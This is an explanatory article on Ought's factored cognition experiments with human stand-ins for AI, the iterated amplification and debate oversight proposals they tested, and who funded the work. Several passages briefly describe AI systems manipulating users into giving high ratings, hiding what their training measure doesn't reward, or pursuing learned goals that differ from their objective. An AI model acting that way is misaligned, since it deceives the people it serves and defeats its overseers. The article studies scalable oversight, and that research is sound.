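# Ought's experiments on splitting hard questions among people, and who paid for them

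## What factored cognition is and why it was tested on people

Factored cognition means solving a complex thinking task by dividing it into small, mostly independent pieces and giving each piece to someone who lacks the full context. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tested the idea in 2018 and 2019 with volunteers and paid contractors. They answered reading-comprehension questions, attempted programming puzzles and judged other people's arguments, each seeing only a fragment of the whole. Donors who worry about the safety of advanced AI funded the work because two proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors depend on whether hard thinking can be divided this way.

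Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought and served as its president. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the work, described Ought's goal as research and tools that use machine learning for deliberation, meaning slowly working through a question. Before the experiments, Stuhlmüller (2017) had asked in *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace* how machine learning could help people think about vague problems. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI and a co-author of both supervision proposals, sat on Ought's board.

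### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* gives the example of someone choosing between glasses and laser eye surgery. The surgeon knows far more than the patient, who can tell whether the advice was clear and persuasive but not whether it was right, and may not find out for years. A conscientious surgeon gives good advice anyway. A machine learning system adjusts only towards its training signal, which is a score or an example, so one trained on patients' ratings could drift towards advice that patients like to hear.

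*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge how well a car drives. The paper describes other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, as "beyond human scale". One person can neither do such a task nor take in enough of the situation to judge someone else's attempt. Waiting for the outcome is slow. In the paper's example of comparing two designs for a public transit system, each data point arrives with a ten-year delay. Developers therefore tend to use a substitute measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a system that optimises it hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

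### Iterated amplification and debate

What Christiano and his co-authors proposed instead, iterated amplification, is a training cycle in which a person works with help from copies of the very model in training. One turn of the cycle runs as follows:

1. A person receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current model answers the subquestion. The person may then ask another, up to a fixed number.
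3. The person reads the subanswers and writes an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains on the pairs of original question and final answer, until it can produce on its own roughly what the person and the copies produced together.

The next round starts with the improved model. At first the model answers at random, so only questions that the person can answer alone yield good training data. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can give it the simple parts of slightly harder questions, which the model then learns to answer too. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for the team made up of a human H and several copies of a model X. The team stays slightly better than X as X learns to match it. To save labour, they also train a second model to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines subanswers. Evan Hubinger, in *An overview of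 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), summarises the simplest version as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model.

The training step keeps the number of workers small, as Stuhlmüller explained in a talk whose transcript Ought (2018) published. Without it, if each worker calls on two others, the number of workers roughly doubles with every level, so a tree n levels deep needs on the order of 2<sup>n</sup> of them. At twenty levels that is more than a million. If a model learns to reproduce the output of one small team before the next team forms, the team never needs more than a coordinator and two assistants, however deep the imaginary tree becomes. Stuhlmüller said that in rich domains this would take much better machine learning than existed in May 2018, and that in some domains it would almost certainly not work.

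Debate uses a contest where iterated amplification uses a cooperating team. Two AI systems take short turns arguing for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training the systems by self-play, as Go programs have been. Its central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though the paper treats whether this holds in a particular setting as a question for experiment.

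Both proposals depend on being able to split hard work into small pieces. For iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues say the key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. If no way of splitting a question helps, the team's answer is no better than the model's own, and the model has nothing to learn from it. They say it is enough for ten copies together to do 10% better than one, however inefficient that looks, because the next round of training builds on the gain.

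In debate, the debaters split the question as they argue. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below some very large number, which no judge could do. One debater states the total for the whole range and the total for its lower half. If the overall total is false, the figure for at least one half must be false too, so the opponent names that half and the first debater has to split it again. With a range of about a million, twenty halvings leave a single number. The judge checks whether it is prime, having only had to add and subtract until then. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), by Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, compares factored cognition to debate because dividing a task into manageable subtasks is similar to zooming in on one easily checked claim. In iterated amplification, however, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion,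 while in debate the answer comes from a debater with a side to defend.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought set out to test the hypothesis that people or models can solve complex cognitive tasks by splitting them into subtasks, and those into further subtasks, until every piece is self-contained and easier than the task it came from. A subtask is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing anything about the larger task. For example, a person working on one piece of a hard physics problem has never seen the whole problem and doesn't need to know that it concerns physics.

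This is much stricter than the division of labour in an ordinary firm. An engineer who designs batteries for a car maker may know little about brakes, but she knows that the product is a car. She can ask a colleague for help, and when her instructions make no sense she can guess what was meant. Workers in factored cognition have none of these advantages. Christiano and colleagues cite the success of human organisations as support for their key assumption. They reasonably add that copies of a model have no office politics and can work one after another where people would have to work in parallel. But people in organisations share a great deal of context, so their success is evidence for only part of what the hypothesis requires.

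Ought kept each person's work short and isolated so that people had to write down whatever mattered, and a model could then learn from it and a supervisor could read it. Someone who works on a question for a month builds up hunches that nobody else can see or copy. According to Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the only concrete way its researchers knew to turn thinking into training data was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. In a later tutorial, also named *Factored Cognition*, Ought emphasized the benefit to supervisors and presented the method as a prerequisite for process supervision. This means checking the steps by which an AI system reaches a result, rather than only the result.

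Ought illustrated the scale with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers appear at once. Together the 101 of you do about 25 hours of thinking. If each assistant has 100 assistants of their own, there are 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of thinking, which is more than a year in a full-time job. The difficulty is that each person remembers only their own 15 minutes. In his talk, Stuhlmüller distinguished two questions: whether such an arrangement can match what a single person could do over time on essentially all important tasks, and whether a large enough tree of assistants can surpass every other systematic approach. The second matters because developers have little reason to adopt a safer way of training if it yields much weaker systems.

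A small case shows what the splitting involves. James Brady, who worked on Ought's later research tool Elicit, took a question that readers of medical research often ask: was this a double-blind study, one in which neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment? He split it roughly like this:

- Was the study double-blind?
  - Were the people taking part kept in the dark about their treatment?
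    - Did the study use a placebo?
      - Where in the paper do placebos come up?
      - Does this one paragraph report that some people got a placebo?
    - Could those taking part tell which group they were in?
  - Were the researchers kept in the dark too?

Whoever works at the bottom gets one paragraph and one question. They need not know what disease the study was about, or why anyone is asking. Their answer, with the phrase that supports it, goes up to someone who has to decide only whether there was a placebo, and from there to someone who combines that with what the participants knew. (Brady had language models in mind as the workers, but the structure is the same for people.)

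Much of the thinking in factored cognition goes into choosing the subquestions. For example, a surgical trial might blind its patients with a sham operation and never mention a placebo. If each reader is asked whether one paragraph mentions a placebo, they would all correctly answer "no", but the answer to the main question could still be wrong. Either the person who writes the subquestions has to foresee this, or someone higher up has to notice it and ask again.

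Other tasks look much harder to split. One of Stuhlmüller's examples is a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, which a reader normally reaches after dozens of easier exercises that build up the right concepts. Strangers with 15 minutes each would have to replace that slow learning with something written down, and he said it was not entirely clear to him how. Another of his examples is a puzzle that someone gives up on at night and solves in the shower the next morning. He also pointed out that a tree of small question-answering steps can in principle carry out any algorithm, as a programming language can. So if the method fails on a problem, it is because people making short contributions could not come up with the right procedure, and whether they can do so cannot be proved from what the tree is able to compute.

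### People in place of models

The experiments in the two 2018 papers did not address this. Christiano and colleagues trained models on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points, and a hand-written program split up the tasks, as a person would in the real scheme. They said outright that their results did not address whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Irving and colleagues built debaters that argued over images of handwritten digits, and the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, which was encouraging for the game but was not evidence about arguments in words.

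Language models of the time could not handle arguments in words. In 2019 Ought built a system around GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. The system broke multi-part factual questions into simpler ones, sent those to Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On estimation puzzles, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, the model's steps matched those of human demonstrators 15% of the time. Ought took this as weak early evidence that training language models to decompose questions might be promising, and said it experimented mainly with people because of the state of machine learning.

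Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made the general case for testing such methods on people in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that much of the uncertainty about debate or iterated amplification concerns people: how well they judge, where their biases lead them, and whether training helps. Researchers can study these questions now by having humans play the parts meant for machines. In human-computer interaction research this technique is called "Wizard of Oz", although participants there usually don't know that a person is playing the machine, and here they would. Irving and Askell cited Ought's project, in which teams of humans mimicked iterated amplification, as work of this kind already under way.

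An adult with a free afternoon could solve the problem alone, so the experimenters limited participants' time or text to make them suitable stand-ins for a weak model. Each participant worked in a workspace, a screen showing one subquestion and a limited amount of text. Ought (2018) at first allowed about 90 seconds per workspace, but came to favour caps on text, for example 400 characters, because time pressure might have been making the problem unnecessarily hard. The judges in 2019 could read 650 characters. Under such limits, a person resembles a weak model that can do one small step but doesn't know about the rest of the job. If many such people can jointly answer a question that none of them could answer alone, that is some reason to expect the same of models that handle a small step about as well as a hurried human does.

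The resemblance is loose, though, because someone with 90 seconds still brings a lifetime of language and general knowledge. Stuhlmüller gave the example of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. Any fluent reader can do this at a glance, but not in a language they don't speak, and a system meant to go beyond human ability can't rely on it. People may therefore succeed at tasks the method itself couldn't handle, or fail at tasks it could because they misread instructions and differ widely in skill. Experiments in which one participant has to defend a wrong answer are also complicated by how people lie. Irving and Askell warned that human liars have tells, such as taking extra time to make something up, and that a win that depends on spotting them may not carry over to a trained model.

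## 2018 to 2020: who paid for Ought and on what grounds

Using people in place of models takes staff, software and participants' time, and by mid-2019 Ought was spending around $1 million a year. Private donors funded this work. The amounts that they or Ought published for 2018 to early 2020 total about $4.6 million. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave about 68% of that, and Paul Christiano, whose proposal Ought was testing, gave at least another 20%.

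The other donors gave much less. They included the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology; the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations that a few managers hand out; the Survival and Flourishing Fund; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million that came from Tallinn through another charity. Ought (2020) announced the last batch of gifts, worth $3.8 million, in February 2020.

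| When | Donor | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 | General support |
| 2018 | Paul Christiano | Not published | Separate grant alongside Open Philanthropy's |
| 2018 | Future of Life Institute | $225,000 over two years | A project on factored cognition |
| November 2018 | Long-Term Future Fund | $10,000 | Small grant, partly a signal to other applicants |
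| March 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 | Unrestricted |
| After December 2018 | Christiano, Ben Delo, Nisan Stiennon | Not published | Donations |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 over two years | General support |
| Late 2019 | Jaan Tallinn | $150,000 | General support |
| Late 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $100,000 | General support |
| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1,593,333 | General support |
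| Announced February 2020 | Christiano | $900,000 | Donation |
| Announced February 2020 | Stiennon and other small donors | $40,559 in total | Donations |

Almost all of the money came as general support grants, which Ought could spend on any of its work. Donors were therefore backing the organisation and its founder, and Ought could switch from one kind of experiment to another without asking anyone.

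About $3.8 million of the $4.6 million in published grants came between November 2019 and February 2020, when the experiments with participants were nearly over, so most of it must have paid for Ought's later work, including the research tool Elicit. The published grants from before November 2019 total only $810,000, which would have lasted less than ten months at $1 million a year. Ought probably spent less than that in 2018, but the gifts of unknown size, above all Christiano's, must have covered a good part of the experiments.

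The January 2020 grant also has two figures. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists $1,593,333, while *Ought — General Support (2020)* from Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists $1,333,333. The difference is exactly the $260,000 that Ought credited to a funding partnership with Delo and Effective Giving, a nonprofit that advised him. In *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Karnofsky (2019) had announced that Delo would provide around $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to allocate. Open Philanthropy abandoned the plan after Delo faced legal charges, and Karnofsky's post now carries a note that Open Philanthropy never received any money from him. Moskovitz and Tuna paid for the grants it had described as partly his. I infer that Ought probably received the full $1,593,333 and that Good Ventures listed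 only the share it first expected to pay. The note doesn't cover Delo's own gift to Ought, which came before the partnership.

### The case for the first grant

Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* gives the fullest reasoning that any institutional donor published, a four-point case for the first $525,000. Ought's staff and Daniel Dewey, the program officer who investigated the grant, reviewed the text.

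Open Philanthropy first called research on "deliberation and amplification" an important and neglected approach to AI safety. It didn't argue for the topic's importance itself but referred readers to a post by Christiano, whom it identified as one of its technical advisers.

Open Philanthropy's next reason was that Christiano, whose judgment it trusted, was excited by Ought's plan and work. This is a normal way to fund a young field, where few people can assess a proposal and the person who devised the underlying idea is likely to be one of them. But Open Philanthropy did not report what in the plan excited him, so readers cannot check his judgment.

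The plan also looked flexible, and Open Philanthropy thought Stuhlmüller was ready to notice problems and change course. This mattered when Ought changed its main experimental method in March 2019. But if donors value a plan because it can change, it is hard to say later that the plan failed.

Finally, Open Philanthropy cited what it called minor indications that Ought was well run and had a reasonable chance of success. Noah Goodman of Stanford was affiliated with Ought, which Open Philanthropy thought would help attract staff and money. Stanford's StartX accelerator had accepted Ought. Stuhlmüller had already done some research, prototyping and testing, and had given public talks at Stanford and the University of Southern California.

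Open Philanthropy did not expect many academic papers from Ought and would treat any as a bonus outside the basic case for the grant. Ought planned to post its results, thinking and code online, and to submit to academic outlets only when that was clearly worth the extra effort. This made sense for an organisation of a few people still working out its methods, but it also made peer review of the results unlikely.

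Together with Christiano's separate grant, the money was meant to cover one to three years of work, depending on how fast Ought hired. Ought expected to use it to hire up to four more employees by 2020, probably a web developer, a research engineer, an operations manager and another researcher. It planned to start with conceptual research and prototypes, then move towards more empirical work depending on the results. In its account of these plans, Open Philanthropy did not mention recruiting participants or measuring how well they did. It justified the grant on broader grounds than the experiments for which people now remember Ought, which were one use of the money.

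### Follow-up and renewal

Dewey was to check in once a year by phone with Stuhlmüller, together with another technical adviser, and to review whatever Ought had published. Open Philanthropy listed what it would want to know:

- whether Ought had made progress on hiring;
- how research, implementation and testing had each progressed;
- whether other researchers were noticing the work or building on it;
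- whether any significant plans had changed.

Open Philanthropy also said it might renew or increase its support if Ought wanted to hire more people while keeping reasonable reserves, or if, after two to two and a half years, Ought wanted to keep a team of four going for longer. In either case Dewey expected to lean strongly towards giving more, as long as Ought's research progress impressed Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers. Other measures of success mattered less to him at that stage.

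This is a kind of test, and a stricter one than asking whether Ought had spent the money as planned, but it has no threshold. Dewey did not say what result would count for or against factored cognition, and an organisation could make impressive progress in learning that the method doesn't work. That is arguably appropriate for exploratory research, but it makes renewal weak evidence about the hypothesis, because a funder could renew after either good results or informative failures.

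### The smaller grants

The Future of Life Institute's grant was the only one that paid for a named project, and its stated purpose comes closest to what Ought went on to do. Elon Musk provided the $2 million for the institute's ten grants in 2018, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019). The named investigator was Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford. In the project's abstract, the applicants proposed to study Christiano's scheme with "humans as stand-ins for AI". Give Freely, a charity data website, lists Evans as an unpaid member of Ought's board based on a tax filing, but it doesn't give the year, so he may have joined after the grant.

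The Long-Term Future Fund's first grant to Ought was $10,000, made in a hurried round in which the fund's managers gave out about $95,500. They wrote in their grant report, *November 2018* (2018), that Ought's approach was interesting and worth trying and that its team was strong. They kept the grant small because they understood that Ought was limited more by hiring than by money, and they meant it partly to show future applicants what sort of organisation they liked. Ought's own figures support the point about hiring. By the end of 2018 it had considered about 60 candidates for chief operating officer without filling the post, and about 70 before hiring one research engineer.

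A few months later the fund gave $50,000 for much the same reasons. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, Matt Wage, one of its managers, added as a further reason that Ought got almost all its money from two sources and was trying to change that. He didn't name them, but they were presumably Open Philanthropy and Christiano. The attempt had not got far by February 2020, when Ought announced $3.8 million in funding, 92% of it from those two.

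Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund decided their gifts in a joint round in late 2019. Six advisers estimated how much good an additional dollar would do at each organisation, and a spreadsheet combined their estimates using weights the donors chose. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), the method favours an organisation that at least one adviser is excited about over one that everybody mildly likes. The announcement gave no reasons for particular grants. Five of the advisers agreed to be named, and two of those, Alex Zhu and Oliver Habryka, had also been managers of the Long-Term Future Fund when it gave to Ought in 2019. The separate entries in the table therefore overstate how many people independently chose to back Ought.

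### Christiano's public case

In July 2019 Christiano explained why he thought Ought was "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment", a phrase Ought later quoted. He disclosed that he was a donor and a board member, and he asked readers for money, an experienced web developer, and people to take part in experiments.

His main argument starts from the problem in the example of the surgeon and the patient: a system trained only towards a measure has no reason to reveal anything the measure doesn't reward. So a developer needs an objective that rewards the system for telling what it knows, even when the developer can't judge the work. Ought's experiments on factored evaluation, in which people judge others' answers piece by piece, explored one possible solution. The person in charge splits up the judging, passes the pieces to other experts, and rewards those experts by the same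 method, until the pieces are small enough to check.

Factored evaluation was a large part of Christiano's best guess at how to align advanced AI, and carrying it out might mean training AI systems to take the places of the people in Ought's experiments. He wanted those experiments to work well on a large scale before such systems existed. He expected early trials to teach him enough to revise the scheme heavily, or to reject it, while mistakes still had minor consequences.

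Christiano's two other arguments did not depend on his views about alignment. The first was that work is harder to delegate when feedback is slow. For example, it is easier to hire someone to run a conference that attendees will rate highly than one that helps them work out how to get what they want. He was more confident that this problem was real than that he and others understood alignment correctly, and he thought progress on it would help AI systems assist with long-term problems. The second was that society would gain from knowing how to delegate open-ended work. He thought this justified a modest research group, but he would not have made it his top priority without the connection to AI.

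He thought an hour's work by a very capable contractor was worth about as much to Ought as a donation of $25 to $50, on top of the $25 the contractor earned. Ought soon had to stop taking applications because it received more than it could manage. He also thought Ought was probably the best place to give an extra dollar for AI safety, and it was the main AI safety project he himself gave to.

His reservations were scattered through the argument:

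- He set aside the possibility that a system might learn a goal of its own that differs from the training objective. Factored evaluation as he described it would not solve that.
- Limiting how much text a judge can read was an artificial handicap. He saw it as a warm-up for cases in which experts know things that they couldn't explain to one judge in a reasonable time.
- He was happy with how Ought had explored the problem but only tentatively excited about how it was carrying out the larger experiments, which had recently begun.

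The second of these matters most for judging the experiments. A judge who can't see an article would understand it if allowed to read it, but someone supervising a more capable system may be unable to follow the material however much of it they read. Christiano gave good reason to want an answer to his question, but less reason to think that puzzles about hidden text would answer it, and he did not claim that they would settle it.

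One reader asked whether there was already a large literature on designing institutions that get experts to reveal what they know, and whether Ought would work with academics. The reply was that economists have studied contracts between employers and experts at length, but that little of this work would help Ought because it mostly covers cases where somebody can eventually see the outcome, not ones where the supervisor can never check it.

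### The grants of November 2019 and January 2020

Open Philanthropy's second grant, of $1 million over two years, came eighteen months after the first. Dewey was again the investigator, but the published explanation is only three sentences long. In one of them, Open Philanthropy described Ought's subject as "factored condition". It did not say what progress had impressed its advisers, or which of the two situations for renewal applied. Ought had reported earlier in 2019 that it had not yet shown factored evaluation to work reliably. Open Philanthropy may well have thought Ought was learning quickly anyway, but an outside reader can't tell.

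A committee set the amount of the third grant. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes it as a group of the foundation's own staff and trusted outside advisers, set up for some of its largest grantees in the effective altruism community (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers). The members read material from the organisations, met to discuss it, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, with the option of saving part of it. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. For example, if three members voted to give an organisation $1 million, $1.5 million and $2 million, it would get $1.5 million, even if they disagreed entirely about why it deserved the money.

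No single person decided on $1,593,333, and perhaps nobody thought that exact figure was right. The members were also comparing Ought with other organisations, which is different from reviewing a research programme. Open Philanthropy did not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether Christiano was one of them or whether any had studied the experiments closely.

Open Philanthropy said it wanted the committee because it had struggled to settle on the right size for these grants, and to know each organisation well enough to provide proper oversight given how much of the organisation's budget it supplied. It also warned that other donors sometimes believed its investigations went deeper than they did. Open Philanthropy wrote this about the whole group of grantees, before Ought's grant. Even so, these comments are in some tension with Ought's praise for donors who were "not afraid to engage with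 the knotty details of our research".

On the merits, Open Philanthropy wrote only that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in its earlier write-ups, which were the three sentences of November 2019 and the four points of May 2018. It used nearly the same sentence for grants totalling $7.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the wording isn't specific to Ought. In effect, all its published reasons for giving Ought $3.1 million date from before Ought had run its main experiments.

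### One person in several roles

Christiano co-wrote the papers that proposed iterated amplification and debate. He also sat on Ought's board, was its second-largest donor and advised its main funder, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was its adviser and was making a grant of his own, and Christiano disclosed his ties to Ought when he asked for donations.

Because of these overlaps, the support for Ought was less independent than it looks. Two of the four points in the case for the first grant depended on Christiano. One was trust in his judgment, and another was the importance of the topic, which Open Philanthropy explained by citing his post. The renewal condition depended on the impressions of technical advisers, including him. Someone who saw that both Open Philanthropy and Christiano had given large sums might have counted two endorsements, when Open Philanthropy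 had relied on Christiano's. Funders could have reduced the problem cheaply by asking a researcher with no stake in the proposals for a written opinion. If Open Philanthropy did so, it didn't publish the result.

Christiano's roles don't show that the grants were a mistake or that he gained from them financially. The tax data that Give Freely reproduces list no pay for him as a board member, and he gave Ought at least $900,000. His donations are good evidence that he believed in the work, but not that he was right. His roles alone don't make the experiments' findings suspect either. A person whose proposal depends on an untested assumption has a reason to hope that it holds, but also a strong reason to find out early if it doesn't. Readers can check for bias by looking at the design of the experiments and at what Ought reported, including the failures.

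Ought was building software for groups of people, limiting their time or reading, and watching where they made mistakes, but no donor in these documents describes this as human-computer interaction research or as human factors research, the study of how people perform with particular tools and procedures. Open Philanthropy classed the grants under risks from advanced AI, the Future of Life Institute paid for work on safe artificial general intelligence, and the Long-Term Future Fund's managers wrote of putting alignment concepts into practice. A reviewer from human-computer interaction or human factors would probably have asked how many participants Ought needed, how much practice they would get and how well they would do without the method. The donors raised none of these points in their published reasons or follow-up questions. Ought sought such advice itself, and in 2019 it assembled a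 board of ten academics, including professors at Stanford, Harvard and the Wharton business school, to review its experiments.

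## 2018: the first experiments, with question trees and relays

Ought's first study with hundreds of participants was about training a model to predict what a person would conclude after some thought. Ought ran it with the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University. This was a later part of Ought's plan, and the study did not involve splitting questions. Conclusions that people reach after long thought are slow to collect as training data. If checking one lecture for mistakes takes five hours, collecting a million such checks is impractical. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested whether adding many quick judgments to a few slow ones would help a model predict the slow ones.

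The researchers recruited volunteers through social media. They had first run a pilot with paid online workers, but struggled to find a payment scheme that rewarded effort without encouraging people to look up the answers. Some questions were numerical comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, which participants had to estimate in their heads. The others were statements by American politicians and journalists, which participants could research online before judging whether they were true. Participants answered each question with a probability and could revise it twice. On a numerical question they had 15 seconds for the first answer, another 60 for the second and another 180 for the third. On a political statement they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people took part, giving 18,577 judgments on the numerical questions and 7,974 on the political statements.

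The data disappointed the researchers. Extra time improved people's answers less than they had hoped, so there wasn't much difference between quick and slow judgments for a model to learn. Half of the participants answered five or fewer questions of a given kind, which made it hard to tell skill from luck, and the best two-thirds of participants may all have been equally good. There were fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for a program to learn from the wording which ones people find hard.

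The best algorithm predicted people's slow numerical judgments with an average squared error of 0.098, compared with 0.138 for a program that always guessed 50%. It pooled other people's answers to the same question and ignored who was answering and what the question said. Two of the researchers then made the predictions by hand and did about as well as a simple model, which suggests that the data contained few patterns to learn.

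The project took about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, and Ought said it produced relatively little scientific gain. Ought decided to review its next academic collaboration every month and cancel it if necessary. It also shelved the prediction problem until it could use data from its own question-splitting work, because lessons from stand-in tasks might not carry over to the task it cared about. The same worry applies to the experiments that followed, which used school test questions in place of much harder ones.

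### One question in Mosaic

Ought's main tool for splitting questions was a web app called Mosaic. Two contractors, Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber, had a first version running by mid-2018. A user could build a tree of questions and answers in it, but the app didn't distribute work among several people, and Ought had only tried it informally with one user at a time. Such trials show little about whether people can answer a subquestion without knowing why it was asked, since a user who answers their own subquestion already knows.

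Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, which it published in March 2018, explains the basic design with a multiplication:

1. One person opens a workspace that shows the question "What is 351 × 5019?", an empty space for work and an empty space for the reply.
2. She asks a subquestion, "What is 300 × 5019?" Someone else, who sees only that, replies 1,505,700.
3. She asks for 50 × 5019, and another person replies 250,950.
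4. The remaining part, 1 × 5019, needs no help. She asks a last helper to add up the three numbers, receives 1,761,669 and sends it as her reply.

Any of the helpers could have asked subquestions of their own, in workspaces of the same form.

With real people, somebody has to decide whether the first person's clock keeps running while she waits for her helpers. If it does, the whole tree has to fit into her few minutes, which defeats the purpose of having helpers. If it stops, she can go on thinking for as long as her helpers take, and the time limit no longer means much. Ought preferred to stop the clock and let a different person take over the workspace once the answer had arrived. The first person in the example may therefore be four people, each of whom knows only what the previous one wrote down. Any idea that the first of them had but didn't write down is lost.

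Unlike a multiplication, a passage from a novel doesn't fit on one line, so Ought put long text behind pointers, which work like closed links. In one example, the task is to summarise a book, and the book is a pointer. The participant opens it and sees one sentence and a pointer to the next. She can read on, or pass a closed pointer to a helper without looking at the text herself. This way, a group can handle a document of any length while each member reads only a little.

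Pointers also let people work on things they have never seen. If the first person in the multiplication hides both numbers, her helper reads only "What is #1 × #2?" The helper can still ask, for example, whether #1 equals 1, and if someone answers yes, the helper can give #2 as the result without seeing it. Instructions written this way apply to any pair of numbers. Writing them is closer to programming than to ordinary conversation, and most people would need practice to do it well.

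Ought's *Patchwork*, a text-only program by Ben Weinstein-Raun, shows the same design in a simpler form. A user can ask a subquestion, rewrite the notes, open a pointer or reply. If she opens a pointer to an answer that nobody has written yet, the program sets the workspace aside until the answer exists. She can also put the unopened pointer in another subquestion, so that one question uses the answer to another before anyone has worked on either. When an identical workspace comes up again, Patchwork repeats the user's earlier action. This assumes that people always act the same way in the same situation, which is roughly what a model trained to imitate them would need.

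Derek Elkins, an engineer Ought hired in November 2018, took this furthest in a successor called Affable. He answered questions about how to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language for describing computations. Affable could then evaluate every other expression in that language without further input from him. But Elkins already knew the right procedure, and people facing a hard question about a text rarely do.

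Ought first planned to have a human manager assign the work in sessions with about five participants, but this was harder than expected. Zak Miller, another contractor, then wrote a scheduler for Mosaic. It kept two people from working in the same workspace, spread effort evenly over the main questions and let people return to a question only after its subquestions had been answered.

Miller also added time budgets. Suppose a main question starts with 20 minutes. The first person spends a minute and a half reading it and gives six minutes to each of two subquestions, which leaves six and a half minutes for whoever combines the answers. The person with the first subquestion can divide its six minutes further. The budget keeps the tree from growing forever, but it forces people to guess how hard a question is before anyone has tried to answer it.

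In mid-2018, Ought thought it should probably have worked out the concepts in a program like Patchwork before building a web app, and it expected to rewrite large parts of Mosaic. It also thought it should already have run simple sessions with several users.

### Seven sessions of an hour

Starting in the autumn of 2018, Ought held seven hour-long online sessions over two months. Each had between 7 and 10 participants, who came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety) and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, which included discussing strategy and giving feedback in a chat as well as working on the questions.

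In six of the seven sessions, the participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. All but the last had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per workspace. The second session, which Ought documented in the most detail, covered five questions and so produced five trees.

The participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted, which Ought attributed to a lack of time. It estimated that a question which takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours with factored cognition. Those ranges imply an overhead of between 6 and 24 times, or 12 times if the 5-minute questions took one hour and the 10-minute questions took two.

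Ought did not say whether it meant hours of labour or hours on the clock, but labour fits the other figures better. With 7 to 10 people working for an hour on five questions, each question got at most 1.4 to 2 hours of work, and less once discussion time is subtracted. If an answer needed one to two hours of labour, the group would finish some questions and run out of time on others, which is roughly what happened. If Ought meant time on the clock, with several people working in parallel, the overhead in labour was larger still. Either way, this is a rough estimate, because Ought reported no timings for individual questions.

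At 90 seconds per visit, one to two hours of work amounts to 40 to 80 visits to a workspace. On each visit, someone has to read an unfamiliar question, work out what it is for, look at a little text and write something a stranger can use. A single reader does almost none of this. She remembers who the characters are after one look at the passage, and she can drop a wrong idea without explaining to anyone why it was wrong.

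The overhead does not refute factored cognition, because in iterated amplification a trained model would take over the work of whole branches of the tree. Stuhlmüller was also willing to accept very inefficient procedures as long as every step was sound. But the overhead matters in experiments where people do all the work. At the same rate, a problem that takes an expert a 40-hour week would take a group of participants 240 to 960 hours. This raises the cost of a conclusive study and is one reason Ought's questions stayed easy. The rate may also change in deeper trees, where mistakes and misunderstandings have more levels to pass through.

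### What Ought changed

Ought's main change of method was switching from time limits to text limits. Miller had added a setting to Mosaic that limited how many characters could enter and leave a workspace.

A time limit keeps a person from building a private understanding of the problem, since nobody gets far in 90 seconds. A character limit keeps the person from seeing the wider context, but someone with 400 characters and no time limit can think about them for half an hour and develop hunches that never reach the page. But slow readers and careful writers do badly under a time limit for reasons unrelated to decomposition. The choice was probably right, although Ought made it on thin evidence, since only one session had run without a time limit. Ought kept the principle in the factored evaluation experiments that its *What we do and why* (2019) describes.

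Ought's early internal trials had shown that writing a subquestion a stranger can understand is a skill, and that people get better at it by seeing how their questions go wrong. Ought therefore looked for participants who would come back from week to week, and collected their strategies in a shared document.

A steady team can also agree on norms. Participants needed one for what to do with spare time. Someone given six minutes for a subquestion who can't see how to use them may return them so that others can use them, or may spend them anyway in the hope of finding something. If half the group does each, nobody can tell whether a short answer means that the question was easy or that the person gave up. By the end of 2018 the participants had proposed norms but did not yet agree on them or follow them consistently.

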